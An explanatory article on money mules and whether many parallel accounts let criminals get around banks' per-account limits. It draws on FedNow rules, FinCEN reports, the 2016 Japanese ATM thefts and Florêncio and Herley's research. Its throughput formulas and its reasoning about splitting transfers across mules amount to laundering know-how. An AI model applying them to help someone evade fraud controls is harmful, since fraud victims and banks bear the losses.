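# Money mules and parallel accounts: can many small accounts get around per-account limits?

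## Per-account limits, structuring and money mules

A per-account limit, or velocity limit, caps how much money one account may send, or how many payments it may make, in a given period. Banks and payment firms set these limits to contain fraud, because a thief who gets control of an account can then move only a limited amount through it in that period. Criminals can respond by using more accounts, most of which belong to other people. A money mule is a person whose account receives and passes on criminal money, knowingly or not. Whether mules let criminals get around the limits, and up to what sums, depends on how the limits work, where usable accounts come from and how soon banks close them.

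### Caps that stop a payment

Limits apply to accounts because a payment system can identify an account at the moment of payment. A payment message includes numbers for the bank and the account, but no reliable sign of who is directing the payment.

FedNow, the instant payment service of the US central bank, lets a sending bank set thresholds for the number of transfers, their total dollar value, or both, over a chosen time frame, according to the operating procedures of the Federal Reserve Banks (2025). The service keeps a running total for each combination of bank routing number and account number, and rejects a transfer that would exceed the threshold. Banks can also set different thresholds for different groups of customers. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* gives the example of a higher cumulative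 threshold for businesses and a lower one for new account holders.

A single-payment cap limits the size of each payment, but a customer who reaches it can pay again, so only a velocity limit restricts the day's total. FedNow's cap is now $10 million per payment, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Increases Transaction Limit to $10 Million*, and banks may set lower ones.

The running total is kept per account number, so a person who controls two accounts has two separate limits. A bank can combine the totals for a customer's accounts in its own systems, and the Reserve Banks describe FedNow's tools as a supplement to such internal controls. But the bank cannot do this for accounts at other banks. FedNow's blocking tool lets each bank keep a list of suspicious accounts at other banks, and the service rejects payments between that bank and those accounts. This tool is also limited because FedNow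 does not share one bank's list with the others, so a mule account that one bank has blocked can still receive money from another bank's customers.

### Thresholds that only create a record

A reporting threshold is an amount above which a bank must report a transaction to the authorities. In the United States, the threshold for cash is $10,000. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the bank must verify the identity of the person at the counter, record on whose behalf that person is acting, and file the report within 15 days of the transaction. The threshold does not limit how much a customer can deposit. A shopkeeper can legally deposit $50,000 in cash from honest sales, and the bank will file a report that investigators may or may not read.

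The cash rule also adds up transactions by person, whereas a velocity limit applies to each account. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the federal regulation as it stood in August 2026, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000, either in or out, in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together. Spreading a day's cash over several accounts at one bank therefore does not lower the total, provided the bank knows who is behind them. A known common owner is not always enough to combine the totals of different businesses. Under FFIEC's manual, banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent until the facts show otherwise.

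Structuring, or smurfing, means splitting transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. In the United States this is itself a crime. The definition covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one or more people, as long as the purpose is to evade the report. Proof of this purpose has been enough since Congress amended the offence in 1994, according to *Structuring*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. A bank that suspects structuring must also file a suspicious activity report, so splitting the cash can itself bring the customer to the authorities' attention.

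People often use "smurfing" more loosely. Ifrim (2026), in an explainer for the trade publication The Paypers, applies it to scam money moved in small transfers across many accounts and channels. Splitting electronic transfers to stay under a bank's velocity limit differs from structuring cash because it evades a cap rather than a reporting requirement. People who do it with stolen money still face charges such as wire fraud and money laundering.

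Reporting thresholds and velocity limits can also change independently. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer. This would mean fewer records but would not change any bank's velocity limits.

### Mules and the accounts they use

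IC3's *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines a mule as anyone who transfers funds on behalf of, or at the direction of, another. That takes in couriers who carry cash, but per-account limits concern the people with accounts. The notice sorts mules by what they know:

- Unwitting mules believe that they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. The person directing them often tells them to keep part of the money as a gift or as pay.
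- Witting mules ignore the warning signs. Bank staff may already have cautioned them, and they go on opening accounts. Most began as unwitting mules.
- Complicit mules know their role. Some regularly open accounts at several banks for the purpose, advertise their services and recruit others.

How much mules know affects the supply of accounts, because unwitting mules may stop when they learn the truth and complicit ones may provide several accounts and recruit a few friends.

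"Mule account" is the wider term for any account used this way, whether a criminal has recruited its holder, rented it, taken it over from its owner or opened it in a false name. FDIC OIG's *Public Service Alert*, from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, warns banks about accounts that fraudsters open with stolen or fictitious identities, or with "synthetic" ones that mix real and invented details. There is also a trade in accounts. *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reports that in a growing number of frauds, criminals arrange mule networks and buy bank and exchange accounts for the laundering before the victim pays.

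Banks counter these methods with identity checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"), on who is opening and using an account. These checks are a real obstacle to someone using a false name but a much weaker one to a recruited mule, who passes them with genuine papers. To catch a mule, the bank has to notice that the use of the account does not fit the customer.

Banks also tend to check identity per customer rather than per account, so a second account can require less checking than the first. This may soon become a permanent rule for companies in the United States. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a proposal from the Treasury's financial crime bureau that would, among other changes, confirm that banks need not verify a company's owners again each time it opens another account.

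### The path of a stolen payment

Suppose that a caller posing as a bank employee persuades a customer to send $4,000 to a "safe" account by instant transfer.

The victim's own bank has the first chance to stop the payment. It can warn her, or reject the payment because it exceeds her account's limit or because the receiving account is on the bank's blocking list. It can also check whether the name she typed matches the name on the receiving account, which is called confirmation of payee and is promoted by FATF. This limit applies to the victim's account, so using more mule accounts doesn't let a fraudster take more from her per day.

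Once the money reaches the first mule account, the mule's bank decides whether to stop it. That bank could have refused to open the account. Now it can hold the incoming money or freeze the account, if it notices something suspicious in time. The FDIC OIG's alert describes a pattern the bank might notice, in which several unrelated people, often elderly, deposit money that is then quickly transferred out.

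Next the mule sends the money on, perhaps in parts, to other accounts. FedNow's thresholds apply to transfers that an account sends, so this is where a velocity limit constrains the mule. Each later bank in the chain has the same chance to intervene, but it usually has less evidence, because the payment comes from an ordinary customer and no victim has complained about that account. The payments consultancy Neopay, summarising a review by Britain's financial regulator, reports that firms were generally good at investigating the first mule account but less active once the money had moved further. Many also waited a long time for replies when they asked other firms about a suspected mule.

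Delays in stopping payments help criminals. The British think tank RUSI found that funds often stay in a mule's account only briefly, and FATF warns that instant payments can move the proceeds on before anyone detects the fraud. FATF's revised standards therefore require countries to be able to suspend payments and freeze money quickly.

The last step is cash-out, which turns money in an account into something no one can freeze or reverse. The FDIC OIG's alert lists cash withdrawals, cryptocurrency, gift cards and transfers abroad as the usual forms. A bank can still refuse the withdrawal, and a crypto exchange or a shop can refuse the sale. After that, the victim depends on an arrest or on someone's willingness to repay her.

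Formal processes for getting money back are slower. FedNow has one for transfers that began with an illegitimate request for payment. The payer's bank has 95 days to ask for the money back, and the receiving bank has 20 business days to answer and may refuse.

### A formula for the money that gets through

An operator, meaning the person or group that controls a set of mule accounts, cares about the sum that comes out at the far end. Four quantities determine it:

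*money delivered per day = new usable accounts per day × throughput per account × share not frozen or reversed × (1 − commission)*

New usable accounts are those that come under the operator's control each day and can receive and send money. This excludes applications that fail the identity check and recruits who back out. Throughput per account is the total an account passes on before the bank closes or freezes it or the operator abandons it. The share not frozen or reversed is the fraction of that total that reaches cash-out. Commission is the fraction that mules, recruiters and account sellers keep.

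In a hypothetical case, an operator gains 10 accounts a day and each account passes on $5,000, so each day's new accounts move $50,000 in total. If 60% of that reaches cash-out, the operator has $30,000, or $27,000 after a 10% commission.

The formula counts each dollar once. Money that goes through three mule accounts in a row uses up capacity in all three, so the operator needs roughly three times as many accounts to move the same sum. For long chains, "accounts" in the formula should be read as "chains of accounts".

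Two further relations bring in time and the cap. When an operation runs at a steady pace,

*accounts live at once = new accounts per day × average lifetime*

where lifetime is the number of days for which an account stays in use. Ten new accounts a day that last four days each make 40 live accounts. A daily cap, for its part, bounds what each account can do:

*throughput per account ≤ daily cap × lifetime*

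An account with a daily cap of $2,000 and a life of four days can pass on at most $8,000. The total money delivered per day is at most accounts live at once × daily cap × share not frozen or reversed × (1 − commission), which here is $43,200.

The operator in the example delivers $27,000, well below that ceiling, because each account passes on $5,000 when the cap would allow $8,000. A modest cut in the cap would therefore change nothing. Halving it to $1,000 would limit each account to $4,000, and the operator would need 12.5 new accounts a day instead of 10 to deliver the same amount. Banks would get the same result by leaving the cap alone and closing accounts after two days instead of four. In this example, a lower cap and faster closure are substitutes, since both can increase the number of new accounts the operator needs.

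The arithmetic treats the four quantities as independent, and the disagreement over parallel accounts is mostly about whether they are. There are three views.

The multiplication view is that new usable accounts are easy to get, so an operator can make up for any per-account limit by adding more of them. The scarcity view is that they are hard to get and banks close them quickly, so the supply of accounts limits the total an operator can move, whatever the per-account limit. The exposure view is that accounts under common control make each other easier to detect, so as a cluster grows, its accounts are closed sooner and a smaller share survive.

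A cluster is the set of accounts that one operator controls. Banks find clusters by linking, which means inferring that separate accounts belong together from what they share or do alike. The multiplication and scarcity views contradict each other because they are opposite claims about the daily supply of accounts. The exposure view is compatible with either. Accounts could be cheap and plentiful, and an operator might still find that adding a thousandth shortens the time the other 999 stay usable.

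## The view that limits can be multiplied away with more accounts

On this view, an operator whose accounts can each send $2,000 a day needs 50 of them to send $100,000 a day. Each account's payments could pass for those of a customer paying a builder or buying a used car. If a bank closes one account, the operator loses 2% of daily capacity until a replacement arrives.

### Accounts as something to buy

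The argument depends on a steady supply of replacement accounts, and official descriptions of laundering as an industry give it some support. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, describes online "guarantee marketplaces" where scam centre operators buy services such as account creation and money laundering. Professional launderers open accounts and set up shell companies for these customers, then move the proceeds through networks of mules or send them abroad as stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. A fraudster who buys this service doesn't have to recruit anyone, and the supplier has to replace any account that a bank closes.

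National borders also slow anyone trying to stop the money. FATF notes that investigators and banks must work within legal and procedural limits, while criminals act in real time. *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023), by FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, warned that online fraud was growing exponentially. By mid-2025, 156 jurisdictions, or 90% of those FATF had assessed, named fraud as a major money-laundering risk.

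Some account holders rent out their accounts. FinCEN's August 2025 analysis, *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, describes Chinese students in the United States who "lend" accounts to launderers for a fee that depends on how much money passes through. FinCEN thinks these fees encourage students to open accounts at several banks.

Adding more names can also get around a per-person limit. China lets each citizen move $50,000 abroad a year for investment and financial purposes. US banks told FinCEN about customers who received several transfers from China within a short time and then spent the money in one payment, often on a house. In some cases the banks understood the senders to be the customer's relatives. Ten relatives can together move $500,000 a year, and the authorities can enforce the limit on the buyer only if they notice that the ten payments fund one purchase.

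British firms closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, or about 650 a day, according to a review by the country's financial regulator that AMLP Forum reports. So many closures are possible only if criminals can get accounts in large numbers, which supports the view that they can get around per-account limits by adding accounts. But the figure doesn't show how many of the closed accounts an operator replaced, or how quickly.

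### What the $312 billion counts

In the same analysis, FinCEN linked about $312 billion in activity to suspected Chinese money laundering networks. These networks take in cash from drug cartels and other criminals in the United States and sell the dollars to Chinese citizens who want to get around their country's currency controls.

To reach this total, FinCEN searched the reports that banks and other firms must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. It selected reports about people with Chinese passports that also contained keywords associated with the networks, then removed false positives by automated and manual review. This left 137,153 reports, which 1,038 institutions had filed from 2020 to 2024. The amounts in those reports add up to $312 billion.

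FinCEN's total is not an estimate of laundered money, nor is it an upper or lower bound. FinCEN warns that a report can include attempted and completed transactions, incoming and outgoing money, transfers between accounts, and a customer's lawful business. If a customer deposits $10,000, moves it to a second account and wires it abroad, the total could rise by $30,000. A bank may also file again about the same customer and repeat the earlier amounts. Some of the activity took place before 2020, because FinCEN selected reports by filing date. The total also leaves out any laundering that banks failed to notice.

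Most of the money is in the larger reports. The average report covers about $2.3 million, but the median is about $86,000. The half of the reports at or below the median can together account for at most $5.9 billion, less than 2% of the total. A report can cover many accounts, so this does not prove that the accounts were large. But one would not expect this concentration if the total came mainly from many small, separate flows.

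Some of the cases FinCEN describes are very large for one person. Banks filed 34 reports on a single student and the company he had set up, with more than $168 million in activity over the five years. Twelve institutions filed 34 reports on another person, whom they often listed as a student, for a total of over $81 million between 2015 and 2024. These customers apparently had accounts with limits high or loose enough for the sums they wanted to move, rather than hundreds of accounts with small limits. Reports that mention students also include many smaller cases, with a median of about $87,000.

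FinCEN has since published more figures, but none update the $312 billion. In the months after the analysis was published, FinCEN received more than 500 reports using its new search term for these networks, covering about $7.1 billion. In its 2026 analysis of scam centres, FinCEN found 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025, with about $12.7 billion in activity tied to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. These totals are smaller because FinCEN selected the reports differently, so they don't show whether laundering has grown or shrunk.

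### The cash machine thefts in Japan

The Japanese case from 2016 comes closer to what the multiplication view describes, because thieves combined thousands of small withdrawals. On Sunday 15 May, people with counterfeit cards withdrew cash from convenience store machines in Tokyo and 16 other prefectures. According to NDTV, they started a little after 5 a.m. and finished shortly before 8 a.m. They made more than 14,000 withdrawals, each of 100,000 yen (about $900), the most the machines would pay out at once.

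The first reports put the total stolen at 1.4 billion yen ($13 million) from about 1,400 ATMs. As the investigation went on, ARY News' *Four more Japanese caught over ATM heist* (2016), from the news agency AFP, reported 1.8 billion yen and some 1,700 machines. Tokyo Reporter later reported 1.86 billion yen, taken in two and a half hours.

The card data came from Standard Bank in South Africa. BusinessTech's *R199 million stolen using South African credit cards* (2016) cites a Japanese newspaper's report that the thieves used data from 1,600 cards. At that number, the early count of 14,000 withdrawals would average almost nine withdrawals, or 875,000 yen, per card.

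The thieves had many cards and used each one many times. The repeated use required no additional accounts, because the limit of 100,000 yen applied only to a single withdrawal. Much of the sum came from this lack of an effective limit per card. If each card had also had a daily limit of 100,000 yen, the thieves could have withdrawn at most 160 million yen with the same 1,600 cards, about a ninth of the early total.

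The number of people involved also limited how much the thieves could take. Police had arrested about 250 people by early 2019, according to Tokyo Reporter. Stealing 1.86 billion yen took about 18,600 withdrawals. If those 250 people had made all of them, each would have made about 74, or one every two minutes for two and a half hours. Police may not have found everyone involved, but the plan clearly needed many people.

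A lower limit can therefore work even against someone with plenty of cards. Macau Daily Times' *Japanese banks tighten up after USD16 million taken from ATMs* (2016) reported that after the thefts, Seven Bank, which runs the machines in 7-Eleven stores, halved its withdrawal limit for foreign cards to 50,000 yen, and the E-net network cut its limit from 200,000 to 40,000 yen. At a Seven Bank machine, the same group would need twice as many withdrawals to take the same sum. They could bring in twice as many people or take twice as long, but more people would increase the chance of an informer, and more time would give the bank a better chance to react.

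The checks were also unusually weak that morning. In a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, security specialists said the thieves needed a country whose machines still read magnetic strips, since the newer chip cards were more secure. That ruled out South Africa. They also needed a country where Standard Bank's fraud software would not block the cards automatically. One consultant thought this excluded most of Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East, Central Asia and Russia, because the software would treat withdrawals there as high risk. Japan had little crime, and most of its banks did not take foreign cards. Experts told Reuters that both Standard Bank and the Japanese side should have noticed a surge of withdrawals in so many places on a quiet Sunday.

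The thieves did not need mule accounts either. They took the cash directly from the machines at Standard Bank's expense, so no receiving bank could question a new customer or freeze incoming money. A fraudster who persuades victims to make bank transfers faces those checks as well.

### Pandemic benefits in other people's names

Fraud against US unemployment programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic was far larger. Each state limited the benefit it paid to each person, so a fraudster who wanted more money needed more identities.

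GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud probably cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO checked a sample of payments against other federal databases and extrapolated the results statistically to the whole programme. The Department of Labor objected that the estimate was probably too high. GAO stood by it, but said that no one will ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty.

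GAO had previously estimated over $60 billion, and the Labor Department's inspector general over $76 billion, according to AEI, an American think tank. A main reason for the increase was that GAO now included an estimate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, one of the temporary programmes. By May 2023 the states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion of it. GAO therefore inferred most of the $100 billion or more from a sample, and investigators have not traced it to particular people.

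The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (2022) instead searched the claims for warning signs. It covers March 2020 to April 2022 and gives the number of Social Security numbers, the identifiers that Americans use for benefits and taxes, behind most of the sum:

| Warning sign | Social Security numbers | Amount paid | Average per number |
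|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims paid in two or more states | 991,793 | $29.0 billion | about $29,200 |
| Suspicious email account | 1,714,188 | $16.3 billion | about $9,500 |
| Claim in the name of a dead person | 205,766 | $139 million | about $680 |

Another $267 million went to claims filed under federal prisoners' Social Security numbers. The averages are rough because the office counted payments only once when they had two warning signs.

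A warning sign also doesn't prove fraud. Dallas Express reports that a later audit for the inspector general examined 185 claims under dead people's numbers in ten states and confirmed fraud in about half of what it tested. Some of the $45.6 billion may also have an innocent explanation, such as a data error.

Even so, the inspector general's figures are good evidence that per-person limits can fail on a very large scale when it is easy to claim under another person's name. It was easy because each state checked its own claims, much as each bank applies limits to its own accounts, so an identity that one state had already paid could look new to another. The law allowed a claimant to collect from only one state, yet nearly a million Social Security numbers were used to collect from two or more. In February 2021, the inspector general recommended that the Labor Department work with Congress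 to require states to cross-match claims that had high-risk features. In September 2022, it reported that the department had still not done enough.

The pressure to pay quickly made this worse. GAO cites the unprecedented number of claims and the need to set up new programmes in a hurry. A bank that opens an account for a stranger is under less pressure, and it can keep monitoring how the customer uses the account.

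### One operator or thousands

None of these totals shows what a single operator can do. The benefit fraud estimates don't break the money down by perpetrator, and the number of investigations suggests that there were many perpetrators. GAO reported that the inspector general's cases had led to over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023, and that the office was opening more than 100 new matters a week. To take $1 billion, one person would have needed about 34,000 identities at the average amount per identity for claims in several states, or about 105,000 at the average for suspicious email accounts.

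The same problem arises with mule accounts. The hypothetical operator in the earlier example gained 10 new accounts a day and delivered $27,000 a day, or $2,700 per new account. In a year, 65 such operators would deliver about $640 million and use about as many new accounts as British firms closed in 2025. Each would have only 40 accounts in use at a time, but a single operator delivering the whole $640 million would need 2,600 in use at a time and 650 new ones every day.

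A single operator needs as many accounts as the 65 groups combined, and getting them takes more than better organisation. Each group can recruit among people it knows, and having more money to move doesn't give an outsider access to those contacts. Many of the accounts are also already being used to move someone else's money. If the exposure view is right, the single operator would also lose accounts faster than the 65 groups do.

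Supporters of the multiplication view have a good reply to the first of these points: the operator can hire existing groups. The Japanese thefts involved members of at least six criminal syndicates, and the individual cases were small. Police accused one group of four of taking 3.8 million yen from machines at five stores near Tokyo. They linked Yu Inoue, whom Tokyo Reporter describes as a key member of the gang, to 43.8 million yen from machines at 43 stores in Fukuoka, a little over 2% of the total. Whoever supplied the card data did not have to build one organisation with hundreds of members, because existing groups could each contribute their own people on the same morning.

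Laundering networks make this easier because they already sell their services to outsiders. FinCEN reports that the Chinese networks work for otherwise unrelated criminal groups and have become prominent partly because they are reliable and charge low fees. A buyer could pay several networks at once without knowing who holds the accounts.

I expect hiring more groups to raise the sum that one buyer can move, but it does not remove the limit on supply. A buyer who hires ten groups gets at most their combined capacity, minus whatever they are using for other clients. If some of them get their accounts from the same marketplace, the tenth may add very little. Offering higher fees could attract new account holders, though it would also reduce the share the buyer keeps. The Japanese groups only had to succeed once, whereas someone with money coming in every day needs groups that can keep working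 after the banks have reacted.

FinCEN's 2025 analysis also has the best evidence of one network doing this for years. A financial institution reported a suspected network of US electronics companies and thousands of Chinese nationals who bought electronics and gift cards in bulk. Between 2019 and 2024 they made over seven million credit card charges, averaging about $860 each and worth more than $6 billion. The companies and the cardholders used online forums to agree on what to buy and where to send it, and the companies paid the cardholders back plus a fee.

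This is about $1 billion a year, far more than the Japanese thieves took, and it shows many people making modest payments for a common purpose. But it is one institution's description of a suspected network, and the total counts card purchases rather than profits or stolen money. The accounts were also large and long-lived. Even if there were 10,000 cardholders, they would have charged an average of $600,000 each. This was possible because a credit limit caps the balance a customer owes at one time, and each repayment makes room for more purchases. The network therefore depended on people who could keep using their cards for a long time, rather than on replacing accounts as fast as banks closed them.

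## The view that usable mule accounts are the bottleneck

The electronics buyers could keep going for years because they had good accounts and kept them. On the scarcity view, such accounts are hard to find, so an operator cannot make up for a lower per-account limit by adding more accounts.

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued for this view in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and again in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* They were writing about thieves who steal a US consumer's bank password and try to empty the account, and they did not claim that their conclusions hold elsewhere.

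### From a stolen password to cash

The argument starts from Regulation E, a Federal Reserve consumer protection rule. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it. The limit applies even if she wrote her PIN on her card, and most banks promise to cover the $50 too.

A bank's promise to refund stolen money would ruin it if a password were enough to send money irreversibly. Any customer could transfer her savings to another account that she secretly controlled, blame a thief, and collect the same sum again from the bank. Because banks make this promise and stay in business, Florêncio and Herley infer that a password alone can start only transfers that a bank can later reverse. For a cashier's cheque or a Western Union transfer, which can't be reversed, the customer has to appear in person with identification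 and sign.

A thief with a stolen password can therefore transfer the money but not keep it. He could open accounts in false names and withdraw cash from them, but US banks required a government document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch. They also froze accounts soon after fraudulent money arrived. If each false account cleared five transfers before the bank froze it, the thief would need one false account for every five stolen passwords.

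It is easier for thieves to recruit a mule, someone who already has an account. The mule accepts the reversible transfer, withdraws the money and wires it abroad in his own name. Since a mule is useful only until the first victim complains, the number of mules and the sum each can send determine how much thieves take. Florêncio and Herley compare stolen passwords to a large lake that drains through a narrow pipe, so reducing the number of passwords stolen may not reduce the amount of money taken.

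In their worked example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. The first two columns below are theirs. The third applies their 2010 paper's guess that banks recover about 30% from mules.

| Party | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After, if the mule repays in full | After, if the bank recovers 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
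| Banks | $0 | $0 | −$6,300 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | −$1,800 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

A mule who repays in full loses as much as the thief gains, which is why Florêncio and Herley call mules the true victims. But they also describe the typical mule as someone with a low income and little money to recover. The 30% figure comes from a report to Congress on fraudulent cheques, and if it is anywhere near right, banks bear most of the loss.

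That correction supports the scarcity view. A bank that lets a customer wire out newly arrived money is in effect lending to him, as Florêncio and Herley point out, so it has good reason to look for customers who pass money straight through. It can call the sending bank and ask whether the deposit was genuine. A victim might otherwise take weeks to notice the theft, so such a call can greatly shorten how long the mule is useful.

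### Evidence of a shortage

Florêncio and Herley support the claim about reversals with five thefts from businesses reported by Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime.

| Business | Stolen | Blocked or reversed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global Title Services | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | 90% |
| Experi-Metal | $1,900,000 | $1,340,000 | 71% |
| Hillary Machinery | $801,495 | $600,000 | 75% |
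| MECA | $217,000 | $147,000 | 68% |
| United Way of Massachusetts Bay | $110,000 | $110,000 | 100% |

Across the five cases, banks stopped or recovered about $4 million of $5 million, leaving about $1 million unrecovered. Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which have no protection under Regulation E and had lost significant sums, according to the blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012). The blogger largely agreed, and added that the paper focuses too much on the money that banks recovered. Five thefts that made the news are also not a representative sample of all thefts.

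A larger case supports the same conclusion, with a lower recovery rate. ACAMS Today's *From Smurfs to Mules* describes a 2010 FBI investigation of thieves who got $70 million of a potential $220 million, about a third. They usually sent each mule account a little under $10,000, so $70 million would have taken about 7,000 transfers. Banks stopped most of the money, but the thieves still found accounts for a great deal of it.

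Whether a reversal worked depended on timing. KrebsOnSecurity (2010), Krebs's own site, reported that the victim or the bank usually noticed within 24 hours, and that the thieves lost whatever was still in the mule's account by then. Recruiters therefore told mules to wait at their computers from 8 to 11 a.m., and some paid a bonus for finishing within an hour or two of the bank's opening. KrebsOnSecurity reported in April 2010 that most of the victims with large losses whom Krebs had interviewed had taken more than a day to notice.

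According to Cisco's *2010 Annual Security Report* (2011), reversals could also fail because the US clearing system for batch payments could only return the full amount requested. If a bank tried to take back $100,000 and the mule had already wired part of it abroad, the bank got nothing unless it tried again with smaller sums.

The second piece of evidence is the low price of stolen passwords. Researchers saw sellers offer access to accounts holding $10 million for $500. The security company Symantec found accounts that it valued at $5.3 billion on sale for $163 million, about 3% of their value. Florêncio and Herley treat 5% of an account's value as a loose upper bound on the price. A thief who sells at 5% gives up 95% of the money to whoever can empty the account, which he probably wouldn't do if he could empty it himself.

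These are asking prices, and the two researchers stress that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. An earlier paper of theirs attributed the low prices to frequent cheating by sellers, which makes buyers unwilling to pay much even for passwords that work. Both explanations may be true, so the low prices are weak evidence for a shortage of mules. Passwords would also be cheap if banks' fraud detection stopped most transfers, and Florêncio and Herley name detection as another possible bottleneck.

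They also quote a Cisco estimate that there may be 10,000 stolen credentials for every mule available to use them. This estimate deserves almost no weight, because Cisco gives no method and attributes it to a single unnamed "money mule expert", who said only that the ratio could be that high. It is also unclear whether the credentials include old passwords, empty accounts and duplicates.

Two actual counts make a better comparison, though each covers only one operation. Researchers who examined Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, which would be about 303,000 a year at the same rate. Cisco mentions a recruitment website that managed more than 4,100 mules in the United States in one year. That is about 74 passwords per mule, so mules look much scarcer than passwords.

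Mules were not scarce in absolute terms. The site's 4,100 mules a year come to about 11 a day, close to the rate at which the hypothetical operator in the first section gained accounts. Krebs put the value of a mule to a gang at slightly less than $10,000, since most gangs dropped a mule after one successful job. If every mule on the site had completed one job, they would have passed on nearly $41 million in the year.

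Cisco explains that handlers kept each withdrawal below $10,000 because larger ones set off banks' anti-money-laundering controls. Legally, that threshold only creates a record and is not a velocity limit, but it worked as a cap because the handlers chose to stay under it.

### The calculation against small transfers

A thief might try to avoid the whole problem by taking sums too small for anyone to notice. Florêncio and Herley reject this with a short calculation. Suppose that he wants $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10, and that each transfer has the same probability *p* of detection. The chance that nobody notices any of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. For at least even odds of taking the full sum, he needs

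*(1 − p)^1000 > 0.5, and so p < 0.0007*

Each transfer must have less than a 0.07% chance of detection. Since customers and banks are likely to detect transfers at a higher rate than that, the two researchers conclude that a few large transfers are the better approach.

The arithmetic is right, but it answers a narrow question. It gives the chance of a perfect run, which matters only if one detection ends the whole scheme. Separate accounts are meant to prevent exactly that. Suppose that the chance of detection is 1% per transfer, about 14 times the permitted level, and that a detection closes the receiving account but leaves the thief with what he has already taken through it. If detections are independent, the expected totals are:

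| Receiving accounts | Transfers planned per account | Expected total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | about $990 |
| 50 | 20 | about $9,010 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $9,900 |

The chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 23,000 in every row, but with 50 accounts the thief can expect to lose only a tenth of the money.

The receiving accounts have to be separate. Passwords are plentiful, so a thief can easily take $10 from each of 1,000 victims, but if all the money goes to one mule, a single complaint leads the bank to that mule. With 50 mules, each receives at most $200, when each could have received nearly $10,000 in one transfer. A thief who has to recruit his mules would waste nearly all of their capacity. The case against small transfers therefore depends on the scarcity of accounts rather than on the 0.07%, and a thief with an unlimited supply of accounts could ignore it. He would still have to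 hope that banks did not connect the 50 accounts, which is the risk the exposure view is about.

Dutch bank records show how thieves handled this choice. Leukfeldt and Jansen (2015), in *Cyber Criminal Networks and Money Mules*, sampled 600 frauds and attempted frauds from one bank's files for 2011 to 2013, which involved 1,005 transfers to 967 mules. They compared phishing, where criminals often had to telephone the victim for security codes, with malware, which can make the transfers automatically. Thieves took a total of €1,000 or less from the victim in 27% of the malware cases and 13.5% of the phishing cases.

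Leukfeldt and Jansen suggest that smaller transfers escape the notice of victims and banks, and that automated attacks are numerous enough for these transfers to add up. This gives some support to the idea of taking less from more people. But nearly three quarters of the malware thefts were above €1,000, far more than $10.

Phishers more often divided one victim's money among several mules, using two or more in 36% of cases and 39 in one case. The group that used 39 accounts for a single theft was not desperately short of them at the time.

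### Payments that banks cannot reverse

The 2010 argument depends on banks being able to reverse transfers, but payment systems have changed since then. With an instant payment service such as FedNow, the money arrives within seconds, and the sender's bank may only be able to request its return. A gang that once needed its mule at the bank counter by ten o'clock can now move the money to another account while the victim is still on the phone.

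This changes the $9,000 example. If a thief uses a stolen password to send an instant payment and the mule's bank does not return it, Regulation E still protects the customer. Her bank loses $9,000, the mule keeps his $900 and the thief has $8,100. The mule loses nothing unless one of the banks or a court pursues him for the money.

The thief still needs a mule. Florêncio and Herley said that a thief wants a transfer to be irreversible and, ideally, untraceable. Faster payments make the transfer irreversible but not untraceable. The bank's records still show which account received the money, so the thief needs an account that does not lead to him.

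Even less of the argument holds when the victim makes the payment herself. The customer who sends $4,000 to a "safe" account, as in the first section, cannot claim that somebody else made the transfer. Regulation E covers unauthorised transfers, so the loss generally stays with her unless her bank or another rule provides for a refund. The fraudster doesn't need a password. The reasoning about dishonest customers doesn't apply either, because a bank can safely make a payment irreversible if the customer has no right to disown it.

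Some of these frauds need no mule because the victim does the cash-out by buying cryptocurrency or gift cards and handing them to the fraudster. FinCEN's figures on cryptocurrency investment scams suggest that such cases are more than a minor exception, although many of those victims may first have paid into a mule's or a shell company's account.

Criminals who receive cryptocurrency still have to spend it. Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues (2020), in *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, reviewed mainly European research and found that online offenders, like traditional ones, preferred cash. Changing digital currency into cash often leaves a trace, and they say this step is probably one of the most important bottlenecks. Larger exchanges asked for identification, so offenders went to private traders, who charged a relatively high commission.

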